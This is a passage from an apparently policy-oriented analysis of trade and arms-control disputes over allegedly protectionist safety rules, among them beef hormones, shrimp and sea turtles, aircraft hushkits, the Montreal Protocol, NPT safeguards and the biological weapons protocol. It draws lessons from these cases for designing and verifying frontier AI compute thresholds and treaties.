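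China and the European Union belong to the arrangement, so China could get a final ruling on a European AI restriction. The United States doesn't belong, so China could get only a panel report on an American restriction. Washington could then keep that report from becoming binding by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Other governments might still find the report useful as an independent opinion on whether the rule's design fits its stated aim.

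### Trade law and a security treaty

Trade law would apply even less to a treaty that limited frontier AI. WTO panels rule on claims under the WTO agreements. They could consult a separate treaty between the United States and China as background when judging a trade measure, but they couldn't enforce it. A country that secretly trained a model above an agreed limit would break the treaty without necessarily restricting anyone's trade.

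A cap that a government applies equally to domestic and foreign developers also gives a complainant little to challenge, even if the government chose the cap to preserve a strategic lead. Tribunals test whether a rule favours domestic producers, so they detect protectionist motives better than strategic ones.

WTO remedies would also be too slow for disputes over frontier AI. Canada first complained about Australia's salmon ban in October 1995, and Australia lifted it almost four years later. WTO rulings normally require a government to change its rule in future, and don't compensate anyone for sales already lost. A salmon exporter can return to a market after four years, but an AI developer shut out for that long might have fallen several generations of models behind.

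## What happened when national safety and environmental rules were suspected of trade motives?

Trade tribunals assess a rule as it stands when they judge it, but disputes over its motive can last decades. In three well-known cases, governments restricted beef to protect health, shrimp to protect wildlife, and old airliners to reduce noise, and foreign critics suspected commercial motives. No final ruling found that the danger was a pretext, but all three governments had to make concessions because they had written or justified their rules badly.

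### Hormones in beef

American ranchers give cattle growth hormones because treated animals gain weight faster and eat less feed. Johnson (2014), in *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*, a study for the US Congress, estimates that about two-thirds of all American cattle receive them, and close to 100 per cent of those in large commercial feedlots. Europeans became suspicious of hormone use in the 1970s, after reports that French veal producers were illegally using a synthetic hormone called DES. Consumers feared a link with hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents. The European Union (then the European Communities) began restricting hormones in 1981, and on 1 January 1989 it fully applied a ban on meat from cattle treated with any of six hormones, which European farmers could not use either.

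Many of those farmers had reason to like the ban because they worried about cheaper beef from the United States. The EU's farm policy had also produced large surpluses that were expensive to store. According to Johnson, observers in the 1980s thought the surpluses were so big that officials would probably support any measure that limited competing imports.

#### The evidence from pig farming

The United States and Canada took the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef to the WTO in 1996. The most awkward fact for the Europeans was that they allowed farmers to mix carbadox, a growth-promoting drug, into feed for piglets, although scientists advising the WTO panel confirmed that it damages genes and can cause cancer. The EU set no limit on carbadox residues in pork, but it tolerated no residue from growth hormones in beef.

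The panel thought commercial interests explained why the EU treated beef and pork differently. Europe had a surplus of beef and seemed to want to reduce it, whereas it had no surplus of pork and wanted its pig farmers to compete abroad. The panel also found commercial aims in the official papers behind the ban, such as getting Europeans to eat more beef and treating domestic producers more favourably. Before the import ban, European farmers had given hormones to a much smaller share of their animals than American and Canadian farmers had, so a ban on hormones was bound to hurt imports more. In August 1997 the panel concluded that the EU's inconsistent levels of protection resulted in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. It also found that the EU had based the ban on neither international standards nor a risk assessment.

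#### What the Appellate Body decided

In January 1998 the WTO Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding that the EU's ban lacked a risk assessment, which was enough to make the ban illegal. Most, if not all, of the studies the EU relied on had concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Other studies linked hormones in general to cancer but hadn't looked at residues in meat.

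One expert, Dr Lucier, did see a danger. He told the panel that about 110,000 of every million women in Europe and North America would get breast cancer, and he estimated that one of those cases would come from eating hormone-treated meat. The Appellate Body calculated that this could mean up to 371 cases in the EU, but it used the whole population. Since the estimate was for women, about half that number would be closer. The Appellate Body set the estimate aside because Lucier had not based it on research into residues in meat.

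The EU had a better argument that hormones might be safe at the approved dose but dangerous if farmers ignored the rules. Europe had seen scandals over smuggled veterinary drugs. The panel had refused to consider such abuse as part of a risk assessment. The Appellate Body said governments may consider it, but found that the EU had never studied how often it happened or how much harm it did.

The Appellate Body reversed the panel on the question of motive. It agreed that the EU had no good reason for treating carbadox so differently. But it rejected another of the panel's comparisons, between hormones given to cattle and those that occur naturally in food. The panel had pointed out that eggs and broccoli can contain more hormone than treated meat. The Appellate Body considered the comparison absurd because a government would have to intervene massively in nature and in people's lives to limit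 natural hormones.

The unjustified difference over carbadox was only indirect evidence of a disguised restriction, and other evidence weighed against that conclusion. Documents from the 1980s showed how anxious Europeans were about cancer and illegal drugs. Some EU members had allowed growth hormones while others prohibited them, so a common market in beef needed a single rule. As for the surplus, foreign farmers who did not use hormones would also gain if Europeans ate more beef. The Appellate Body therefore declined to infer that the ban was "not really designed" to protect people from cancer.

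This reasoning makes a strong case that the fear was real, but a weaker one that commercial motives were absent. A ban on a cost-cutting technology can suit farmers who already manage without it, because they give up little while their rivals lose an advantage. Yandle explains the American scrubber rule by the same kind of gain. But four or five EU members had allowed some of the hormones, and their farmers did lose something, which makes simple protectionism a poorer explanation.

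Later in 1998, the Appellate Body did count a missing risk assessment as a sign of disguised protection when it ruled on Australia's salmon ban. The most likely reason for the different result is that Europe's ban covered its own farmers, while Australia seemed to have no similar controls at home.

#### Twenty years of retaliation and bargaining

Both sides said they had won. According to CORDIS's *WTO ruling in favour of EU position on hormones*, the European Commission welcomed the decision as a victory for consumers because the Appellate Body had reversed two of the panel's three main conclusions. But the ban still broke WTO rules, and the EU missed the 13 May 1999 deadline an arbitrator had set for it to comply.

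Arbitrators then estimated the yearly harm to American exports at $116.8 million, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). On 26 July 1999 the WTO authorised retaliation up to that amount, and the United States imposed duties of 100 per cent on a list of European products. Canada received authorisation for 11.3 million Canadian dollars, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*.

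The EU accepted this loss for years, but that is weak evidence that its safety motives were sincere. The duties fell on whatever European products Washington had listed, so cattle farmers could keep their protection while other exporters paid for much of it.

The EU also commissioned 17 studies to look for the missing evidence, and in 1999 its scientific committee said there was evidence that one of the six hormones, estradiol-17β, causes cancer. In 2003 the EU banned that hormone permanently and the other five provisionally, saying it needed more data. The provisional bans followed the WTO rule that lets a government act on incomplete science if it keeps investigating. But the Americans objected that the EU had focused on one hormone and still hadn't produced a risk assessment. They could also cite reviews from 1999 and 2006 by a committee in Britain, then an EU member. In 2007 the EU's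 food safety authority said it was unknown whether hormone residues contributed to the cancers associated with eating red meat.

A second round of litigation settled little. In March 2008 a panel found the European evidence insufficient, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding in October. It let the EU keep the ban and the United States and Canada keep their sanctions.

Negotiators ended the dispute without settling the scientific disagreement. Under a memorandum of 13 May 2009, the EU agreed to admit more duty-free beef from cattle raised without the hormones, and the United States cut its list of punitive duties. The EU later reserved for the United States 35,000 tonnes of a yearly quota of 45,000 tonnes open to all qualifying countries, with the US share phased in over seven years, according to EEAS's *The European Union and the United States sign an agreement* (2019), a notice from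 the EU's diplomatic service. The European Parliament approved this by 457 votes to 140 in November 2019 (European Parliament, *EU/USA Agreement on the Allocation of a Share*, 2019).

The settlement is better evidence of European motives than the sanctions were. If the EU had only wanted to keep American beef out, it would have had no reason to offer duty-free access for hormone-free beef. That beef doesn't carry the danger the EU had cited, so a government worried about the danger could admit it without endangering health. But the 45,000-tonne ceiling serves a commercial purpose, not a health one, and the EU doesn't claim otherwise. European officials probably wanted both to avoid a possible cancer risk and to protect cattle farmers, and the settlement let them pursue the second aim through ordinary trade policy.

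### Shrimp and sea turtles

Shrimp nets can trap and drown sea turtles. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it thought did too little to protect the turtles, and several Asian governments complained. American shrimpers stood to gain, as domestic producers do from almost any import ban. But GATT's conservation exception requires limits at home too, so the United States could rely on it only if it also required its own fleet to protect turtles.

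The successful complaint concerned how the United States treated other countries. In October 1998 the Appellate Body ruled that the ban involved arbitrary and unjustifiable discrimination, which the chapeau forbids. The main reason, according to *United States—Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* from the legal-education site Quimbee, was that exporting countries had to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States.

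A rule that requires other countries to adopt a programme identical to the American one can exclude foreign producers even if the government that makes it cares only about turtles. Another country might fish in waters with few turtles, or protect them just as well by closing a fishing ground for part of the year. The rule would still keep out its shrimp, which would not help turtles but would reduce competition for American shrimpers. Either an official who trusted the American method or one who wanted to keep foreign shrimp out could have written such a rule.

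The United States had until 6 December 1999 to comply. It kept the ban but applied it differently. Malaysia argued that this wasn't enough and returned to the WTO in October 2000, but a panel rejected its complaint in June 2001. The Appellate Body upheld the panel's ruling on 22 October, and Pruzin (2001), a trade reporter in Geneva, described its decision as an American victory. WTO members adopted the decision on 21 November, according to the official notice, WTO's *United States* (2001).

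So the United States could keep its ban on shrimp from countries that failed to protect turtles, but it could no longer require them to copy the American programme. The revised scheme gave foreign fleets more ways to qualify, which would have made it worth less to Washington if the only aim had been to help American shrimpers. Washington's willingness to revise the scheme is therefore some evidence of a real interest in turtles. The evidence is modest, because the United States had already lost a case and would have faced retaliation if it had refused.

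A state could make the same mistake with AI by accepting safety tests only from its own laboratories. A foreign developer with equally safe models would then have to get them tested by its competitors' home country.

### Hushkits and airport noise

In the 1990s, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets world standards for aircraft, had two noise standards for most airliners in service: Chapter 2, from 1971, and the stricter Chapter 3, from 1977. In 1990 its members agreed to phase out Chapter 2 aircraft by 2002. Airlines could buy new jets or fit their old ones with hushkits, modifications that made them quiet enough for Chapter 3. *Aircraft Hushkits* (Fischer 2000), another study for the US Congress, puts the cost of a hushkit at a couple of million dollars or less, when the smallest new jet cost more than $30 million. Many American airlines were losing money in the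 early 1990s and chose hushkits.

European officials said hushkitted aircraft were still too loud. Some met the Chapter 3 noise standard only narrowly. By one estimate, aircraft noise affected 15 per cent of the EU's population. American airlines were also about to replace many of their hushkitted jets, and Europeans feared that the old ones would end up at their airports.

The EU responded with *Council Regulation (EC) No 925/1999*, adopted on 29 April 1999. It covered jets that originally met only the older standard and were later modified to meet Chapter 3. EU countries could not add these jets to their registers. From April 2002, such jets registered elsewhere could not use EU airports unless they had flown there between April 1995 and April 1999. The regulation exempted jets whose owners had completely replaced the engines with ones that had a bypass ratio of 3 or more.

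A jet engine's bypass ratio compares the air that flows around its hot core with the air that goes through the core, where it mixes with fuel and burns. At a ratio of 3, three times as much air goes around the core as through it. The bypass air leaves more slowly, so a higher ratio lowers the average speed of the exhaust and makes the engine quieter. The ratio is therefore a reasonable guide to noise, but it doesn't measure noise directly. ICAO already had a standard that did, Chapter 3, which sets decibel limits for an aircraft's noise at three points: during take-off, to the side of the runway and on landing.

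#### Who would pay

The rule mainly affected American companies. Fischer cites a count of 1,634 hushkitted single-aisle jets worldwide, of which 1,361 flew in North America and 186 in Europe. All the major hushkit makers were American. Every aircraft built by Airbus, Europe's large manufacturer, already met Chapter 3. The American aerospace industry put its losses at about $2 billion, mostly from lost hushkit sales, but gave few details of how it reached that figure. European officials thought the estimate was exaggerated.

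An executive at an American engine maker called the rule "nothing more than a protectionist measure masquerading as an environmental initiative". She had several facts on her side:

- The EU had replaced a limit on noise with a limit on engine design. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hushkitted jet with a bypass ratio of 2 measured 4 decibels below the Chapter 3 limit, and a jet built to Chapter 3 with the same ratio measured 1 decibel below it. The rule would exclude the quieter of the two. The United States told ICAO that Chapter 3 jets with bypass ratios below 3 were indeed in service and exempt.
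- Hushkitted jets already on an EU register could stay there and keep flying, although they were as loud as the ones the rule kept out.
- In 1992 the EU had required its members to make an exception in their noise rules for jets that could be fitted with hushkits. In 1998 the Commission still acknowledged that such jets formally met the strictest international standard.

Other facts don't fit a plan to help European industry. Airbus opposed the regulation because its customers wanted to be sure that no government would suddenly restrict the aircraft they had bought. Omega Air, an Irish company that refitted old Boeing jets, sued to overturn it. The regulation also had a purpose besides reducing noise, since older engines burn more fuel and hushkits tend to make them burn even more.

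Fischer mentions another possible motive besides protectionism and noise reduction. For years the EU had wanted ICAO to adopt a stricter noise standard, and it believed the United States was blocking one. Some observers thought the hushkit rule was meant to restart those talks or to retaliate against the United States. The EU may also have chosen hushkits opportunistically, simply because it could give voters some relief from a real noise problem at little cost to its own companies.

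American motives weren't purely legal either. Congress told US negotiators to protect American airlines and manufacturers from any disadvantage under a new noise standard. In March 1999 the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, if the EU adopted its rule. The European Commission complained in *Actions against noise nuisance in the airports* (2000) that the United States had also acted unilaterally, by deciding to phase out Chapter 2 aircraft on its own timetable before ICAO members had agreed on one.

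#### A complaint, a judgment and a repeal

The EU delayed the rule by a year to allow for talks, which failed. On 14 March 2000 the United States filed a formal complaint with ICAO under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation. It argued that the rule departed from ICAO's standards, discriminated by country of registration and harmed mainly American interests. The rule took effect on 4 May.

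Europe objected to the procedure. FlightGlobal reported its arguments that the Americans hadn't negotiated enough, that they should have gone through European courts first, and that ICAO had no power to annul the rule. ICAO's Council refused to dismiss the case, but the two sides made a deal before it ruled on the complaint itself. In late October 2001, the EU promised to withdraw the regulation and the United States promised to withdraw its complaint, according to Agence Europe (2001).

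Omega Air's lawsuit did produce a ruling, in the EU's favor. In its *Judgment of the Court of 12 March 2002* (2002), the European Court of Justice accepted that separate limits on noise, fuel use and emissions would have been very complicated, and that a single technical criterion could remove uncertainty. But the court considered only whether the EU had made an obvious mistake, and it declined to apply WTO law. The judgment shows that the bypass ratio was a defensible choice, but not that it was fairer or more accurate than decibels.

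Two weeks later, the EU repealed the rule anyway. The European Union's *Directive 2002/30/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), adopted on 26 March, replaced it with an approach that ICAO members had agreed on the previous autumn. Individual airports could restrict aircraft that met the Chapter 3 noise limits by 5 decibels or less, but only after weighing the costs and benefits and trying every other way of reducing noise. In FlightGlobal's *ACI lambasts EC as it backs down on noise*, the president of the European airports' association said that ICAO had given in to American pressure and that local officials would now produce a patchwork of rules.

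He may have been right about the pressure, but the new approach was also better designed. It regulated jets by how loud they were, so a hushkitted jet that was quiet enough could land.

### Compute thresholds as a similar shortcut

A compute threshold resembles the bypass ratio. Danger is hard to judge, so officials limit a number that tends to go with it. Both numbers are simple, and engineers can explain why they matter, but both misclassify some products. A specialised model trained with little computation might be good at designing pathogens, while a much larger model might be harmless. The choice of number also determines whose products the rule affects.

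The exemption for aircraft already on European registers also has a likely counterpart in AI rules. A government that applied a threshold only to future models would spare companies that had already released large ones. It might have good reasons, since it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. But newcomers would face a burden that established companies had escaped, and foreign governments would notice if most of those companies were domestic.

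The comparison is unfair to compute thresholds in one important respect, because using a proxy is much less suspicious when no better measure is available. The EU could have used decibels, because ICAO had agreed on how to measure them more than 20 years earlier. Governments have no accepted unit for how dangerous an AI model is, and Scher and Thiergart defend the compute threshold as a stopgap for this reason.

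The two numbers also affect different companies. Low bypass ratios are found in old engines, so the hushkit rule restricted equipment that Europe hardly made and did not affect the newest jets. A compute threshold covers the largest models, which usually come from the leading companies. If a country with leading developers adopts one and applies it at home, its own firms are affected first. A country without such developers is closer to the EU's position in 1999, because most of the burden falls on foreign firms.

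A compute threshold is harder to enforce fairly, though. A jet engine's bypass ratio is a physical property that an inspector can check at any time. To check how much computation was used to train a model, an inspector needs records of the training, and the developer may be the only one with a complete set. The link between compute and danger is also less stable because algorithms keep improving, while new engineering knowledge doesn't make an engine with a given bypass ratio louder.

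The hushkit settlement suggests a way to make a computation threshold easier to trust. Under the 2002 approach, whether an airport could restrict a jet depended on the jet's measured noise. A government could likewise use computation only to choose which models to test, and then base restrictions on the results. The tests would be much less precise than noise measurements, but a foreign developer could at least show that its model was safe.

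### What the disputes had in common

| | Beef hormones | Shrimp and turtles | Hushkits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger claimed | Cancer and other harm from residues in meat | Turtles drowning in nets | Noise near airports |
| Who stood to gain | European cattle farmers | American shrimpers | Possibly European aircraft makers, though Airbus objected |
| Treatment of home producers | Same ban | Also had to protect turtles | Aircraft already on EU registers exempt |
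| Main fault | No adequate risk assessment | Foreign countries had to copy the American programme | Engine design stood in for measured noise |
| Finding | Illegal, but not a disguised restriction (1998) | Aim accepted, discrimination found (1998); revised scheme accepted (2001) | None from ICAO on the merits; upheld by the EU's own court (2002) |
| Outcome | Ban kept; quota for hormone-free beef | Ban kept on changed terms | Rule repealed and replaced |

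Commercial gain predicted the results poorly. Home producers could expect to benefit from both the beef and shrimp rules, and the beef case had the most evidence of a commercial motive, including surpluses and official papers. Yet the Appellate Body cleared the beef ban of being a disguised restriction on trade. Commercial gain seems to predict whether someone will complain better than it predicts whether the complaint will succeed.

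The governments lost on points where they couldn't connect a feature of the rule to the danger. The EU had no study of how hormone abuse affected meat, and the United States couldn't explain why only its own programme would save turtles. Rulings on Brazil's exemption for tyres from neighbouring countries and the American exemption for menthol cigarettes fit the same pattern. Applying the same rule to domestic producers helped a government answer the charge of disguised protection, but didn't make up for missing evidence.

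These disputes are not a representative sample. They are famous partly because they were hard, and they all involved governments that could afford years of litigation. They exclude safety rules that nobody challenged and rules that governments quietly withdrew after a complaint. The pattern across them is therefore useful for deciding what to check in a new rule, but not for estimating how often suspected rules turn out to be protectionist.

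## How did earlier treaties deal with suspicions of commercial advantage?

A government that suspects the motive behind another country's rule can complain about it, but one negotiating a treaty can change the terms before accepting them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 were both adopted despite accusations that they favoured the industries of the countries promoting them. A 1946 plan to control atomic energy and a draft protocol on biological weapons, abandoned in 2001, did not overcome similar objections. Suspicion was strong in all four cases, and the two treaties succeeded largely because negotiators found terms that a suspicious government could accept without having to determine the other side's motives.

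### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists suggested that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont was the largest producer, with more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. For a decade it argued that the science was too uncertain to justify limits, but in September 1986 it announced that it supported international limits.

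European producers feared that DuPont had changed its position because of a technical breakthrough in substitutes, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled the same suspicion in *Ozone Diplomacy*. The suspicion had some basis, since DuPont had identified HFC-134a, which became the leading replacement, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980 (Dialogue Earth).

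DuPont also stood to profit from a ban. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, so even at the bottom of that range it could earn the same revenue from a fifth of the volume. Making the substitutes required difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, which would keep most competitors out. CFCs had become a poor business, since their inflation-adjusted price had barely moved in more than ten years. But no customer would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the new market.

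DuPont's CFC patents expired in the 1940s, according to *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998), so the accusation that it wanted a ban because they were about to expire, which its officials denied, is wrong. It is also doubtful that the company had secretly made a breakthrough in CFC alternatives, because it had stopped funding its research on them in the early 1980s, and Maxwell and Briscoe describe its progress by 1986 as limited.

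DuPont's behaviour over time is more informative than its statements. It fought regulation from 1974 to 1980, while scientists were warning about CFCs. In the early 1980s CFCs were already only marginally profitable, but scientific estimates of the damage had fallen and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont did not ask for a ban then, although a ban would have created the same market for substitutes. It changed its position only after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1986 its own scientists found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested, and its managers expected strict American regulation if they did nothing. So neither scientific warnings nor low profits had been enough separately. The danger, the threat of regulation and the hope of profit probably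 all contributed, but because they coincided, nobody can say how much each mattered.

In March 1988, less than a week after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. This may be true, but the managers didn't need to discuss money again because, as Maxwell and Briscoe point out, they had already decided in 1986 that the company's future lay in substitutes.

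DuPont also didn't get everything it wanted from regulation. It had preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, which cost DuPont the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. These losses are weak evidence of motive, because DuPont didn't foresee most of them.

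The Europeans who suspected a commercial motive also conflated DuPont with the US government, but DuPont wanted a slower phase-out than the US Environmental Protection Agency did. The government's own commercial worry was about equal treatment, and a government can want foreign firms to share the cost of avoiding a danger that it sincerely fears. The environmental group NRDC had sued the agency for failing to regulate CFCs and won a settlement that required a decision on domestic production by 1986. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the Reagan administration knew that without a treaty American companies would be the only ones barred from using CFCs.

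European governments had commercial interests too. When the United States banned most CFC spray cans in the 1970s, they refused to follow, and their producers kept selling. By Maxwell and Briscoe's figures, US manufacturers lost about 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban. The governments most suspicious of American motives were therefore protecting companies that had gained from that ban.

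### Terms that worked with mixed motives

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol wrote terms that limited what any country could gain at another's expense. They did this without ever establishing why DuPont had come to support controls on CFCs.

The first was the control formula. The protocol limited both production and consumption, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes of CFCs, imported 10 and exported 30 would have consumed 80. A limit on production alone would have let producing countries supply their own customers first and cut exports, leaving importers with most of the shortage. A limit on consumption alone would have let producers keep making CFCs for countries outside the treaty. In a recollection published by ADST, which collects diplomats' oral histories, an American negotiator named Butcher explained that limiting both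 meant neither producers nor consumers would bear all the costs.

The formula also weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. The limit applied to a whole group of chemicals, so each country could choose which ones to cut. Japan, for example, could keep more of the solvent its electronics firms needed if it cut other chemicals in the group further. This avoided the fault in Europe's hushkit rule, which judged aircraft by an engineering feature instead of by how much noise they made.

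The Montreal Protocol required countries to freeze CFC consumption at 1986 levels and then halve it by 1999. It also required expert panels to review the science, technology and costs at least every four years, starting in 1990. Without the panels, every proposal to tighten the limits would have come from a government whose companies might profit. Industry scientists took part in such reviews, and a DuPont scientist had been the only industry member of the panel whose findings led the company to announce in 1988 that it would phase out CFCs. Their knowledge was hard to replace, and the other members could check what they said.

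Developing countries had a different complaint. Industrialised countries used more than 80 per cent of all CFCs, but poorer ones would have had to buy expensive substitutes from the companies that had caused the problem. The protocol gave countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year an extra ten years to comply, but this wasn't enough for China and India, which stayed out. In London in 1990, the parties added the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra costs of switching. Its executive committee has equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries, so the donors can't decide alone who gets the money. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

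The fund did not reduce DuPont's profits, and may have increased them by helping poorer customers pay for substitutes. The parties also rejected compulsory licensing, which would have forced the large companies to share their technology. Maxwell and Briscoe count small producers in developing countries as the main losers. The fund was useful because governments that got help with their costs had less reason to care who profited from the treaty.

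Finally, members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that refused to join. This kept outsiders from taking over the markets that members were giving up, but it could also have protected members' producers from competition. The negotiators reduced that risk by exempting any outside country that the parties found to be meeting the same limits.

European producers had another reason to drop their opposition. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how DuPont and the British company ICI first opposed a binding treaty and then supported one, influencing their governments both times. ICI could also make substitutes, and once the large European companies expected to share in the profits, they cared much less that DuPont had expected to profit first. Benedick (2005) told a Senate committee that President Reagan had endorsed the protocol and the Senate had ratified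 it unanimously.

### Nuclear inspectors and industrial secrets

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. All other members had to agree not to build any and to accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check their records and inspect their nuclear plants to confirm that no material went into bombs. The treaty did not require the five to accept safeguards.

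West Germany, Japan and Italy were building civilian nuclear industries that would compete with American, British and French ones. They worried that inspectors would interrupt work at their plants and pass on what they saw. Goldschmidt, a French chairman of the IAEA's board, adds in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that the three countries expected the nuclear powers' civilian industries to benefit from military research.

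A declassified American history released by the U.S. Department of State (2018) details these objections in the autumn of 1967. The Japanese ambassador in Geneva thought it was enough to check the flow of nuclear material, and feared that the Soviet Union would demand inspection of every facility. An Italian official predicted that investment would move to France, which had refused to join the treaty. The Americans doubted this, but offered to add wording that let inspectors examine a facility only as far as they needed to check the material inside it.

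The objectors' motives were also open to question. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, accused West Germany and its partners of trying to evade "honest" verification. These countries belonged to Euratom, which ran its own inspections in the European Community, and the Soviets regarded that as Germans inspecting themselves. Even an American official, Adrian Fisher, concluded from a West German paper of November 1967 that Bonn seemed to want no IAEA inspectors in the Euratom countries. Strict confidentiality rules would have satisfied a government that feared only for its trade secrets. But Bonn also wanted to keep Euratom strong, so its position doesn't show that it hoped to build a bomb.

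#### Johnson's offer

On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson tried to remove the commercial objection. He said that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves", words that Carter (1978) later repeated in *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement*. Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance, once safeguards applied under the treaty. Britain's disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, made a similar offer on 4 December.

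Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, called Johnson's offer "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". But at a NATO meeting on 6 December, West Germany still attached conditions to the inspection article, and Italy could not support any of the three drafts under discussion. The allies had known since at least September that the offer was coming, so they had already taken some account of it.

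Goldschmidt thought the offer was mainly a psychological gesture. The United States and Britain would decide for themselves which plants to exclude, and he doubted that the IAEA would spend much on inspections with no practical value. He compared the two countries to a traveller who may choose which suitcases to show the customs officer. The Soviet Union said it would never make such an offer, but it concluded an agreement of this kind years later.

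His criticism is correct about stopping the spread of weapons, because a country that openly has nuclear weapons gains little by diverting material from a power station. But the offer was meant to address the suspicion that inspection would expose trade secrets. If the Americans had designed inspection to collect foreign trade secrets, or thought it would do so anyway, they would have had good reason to keep the same inspectors out of their own most advanced plants. Letting them in was evidence that the Americans neither intended nor expected this.

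#### Which plants to inspect

The value of this evidence depended on which plants the inspectors visited, and the IAEA could not afford to visit all of them. The US Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation explains in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency* that the United States and Britain had offered as many plants as there were in all the countries without nuclear weapons, so inspecting every plant would have doubled the safeguards budget. Australia suggested full inspection only for plants that had an advanced design or were sensitive in international competition, and Italy, Japan and West Germany agreed. This compromise saved money on ordinary reactors and concentrated inspections on the plants where the United States had most to lose from a leak.

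In 1970 and 1971, a committee of nearly 50 governments also drafted standard terms for inspection agreements, and many of them went unchanged into the American agreement of 1977. Several protect commercial secrets:

- The IAEA must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and may pass specific information only to its board and to staff who need it.
- It may ask only for the minimum information it needs.
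- If a government considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors must study the drawings on its premises instead of taking copies away.
- Inspectors should concentrate on key points in the flow of nuclear material, and must avoid interfering unduly with a plant's operation.

These rules protected a German company's secrets even if someone in Washington wanted them. They worked because an inspector can account for uranium by weighing and measuring it, without learning everything about how the plant works.

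#### What became of the offer

The American agreement took effect in December 1980, ten years after the treaty did. The United States listed more than 200 plants as eligible for inspection, and in 1981 the IAEA chose two commercial reactors and a fuel factory. It switched to a different fuel factory and two other reactors about every two years until 1988. From 1983 to 1985 it also inspected a new centrifuge plant for enriching uranium at Portsmouth, Ohio, where inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls unannounced. This was probably the best test of Johnson's promise, since West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands were developing centrifuges in a joint commercial venture.

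After that the commercial purpose faded. In 2020 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported in *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* that the IAEA had inspected 12 NRC-licensed plants since 1980 and had selected none for inspection since 2010. According to another NRC page, more than 250 licensed plants have been on the list at some time, so the IAEA inspected fewer than one in 20. *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, which also covers government plants, counts more than 700 inspections at about 20 sites. The other four nuclear powers also made offers, three of them narrower than the US offer. In 2024 the IAEA was still checking selected facilities in all five countries.

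The United States kept its promise, which was only to permit inspection, but this didn't equalise the burden. Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) attributes this to the cost and small benefit of inspecting countries that already have bombs. In 1996 an American laboratory estimated that safeguards on all the nuclear materials at about 875 sites in the five nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year. The IAEA was using 8,200 at the time.

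Some governments still ask for more inspection in the five nuclear powers, on grounds of fairness. Most countries without nuclear weapons care much more that the five haven't disarmed. Johnson's offer had answered the charge that the treaty served American nuclear companies, but not the charge that it preserved American military power. The five promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India objected to the treaty as discriminatory and never joined.

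### The biological weapons protocol

Commercial secrecy helped to defeat a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. The 1972 treaty bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add some. Under the 2001 draft, governments would have declared certain laboratories and factories, and international teams would have visited some of them at random and investigated suspected violations.

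On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said further changes could not save it. He argued that it wouldn't catch cheaters and would put confidential business information and American defences against germ weapons at risk. The talks needed consensus, so they collapsed.

Protecting commercial secrets was a more serious worry in biological inspections than it had been at nuclear plants. A drug company's secret may be a microbe or the conditions for growing it, and a few cells wiped from a surface could be enough for a competitor to copy the microbe. Equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons, so inspectors can't simply look for a forbidden machine. The United States had the largest biotechnology industry to protect, and its drug companies' trade association had opposed routine visits.

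The draft protocol tried to protect companies by letting the host country decide how much visitors saw on a routine visit. Each such protection also made a visit less likely to reveal a weapons programme. American officials could therefore complain, without contradiction, that the protocol was too intrusive for companies and too weak to catch anyone.

But commercial secrecy may not have been the decisive reason. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running secret projects to study germ weapons, including one that built a small germ factory from parts anyone could buy. Officials called the work defensive. Declaring it to foreign inspectors would have been awkward, and protecting business information was an easier reason to give in public. The American chemical industry had helped design the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention a decade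 earlier and supported joining it, so a large industry with secrets doesn't always prevent an agreement. Chemical inspectors have an easier task, though, because they can set their instruments to report only the listed chemicals.

### The Baruch Plan and the order of disarmament

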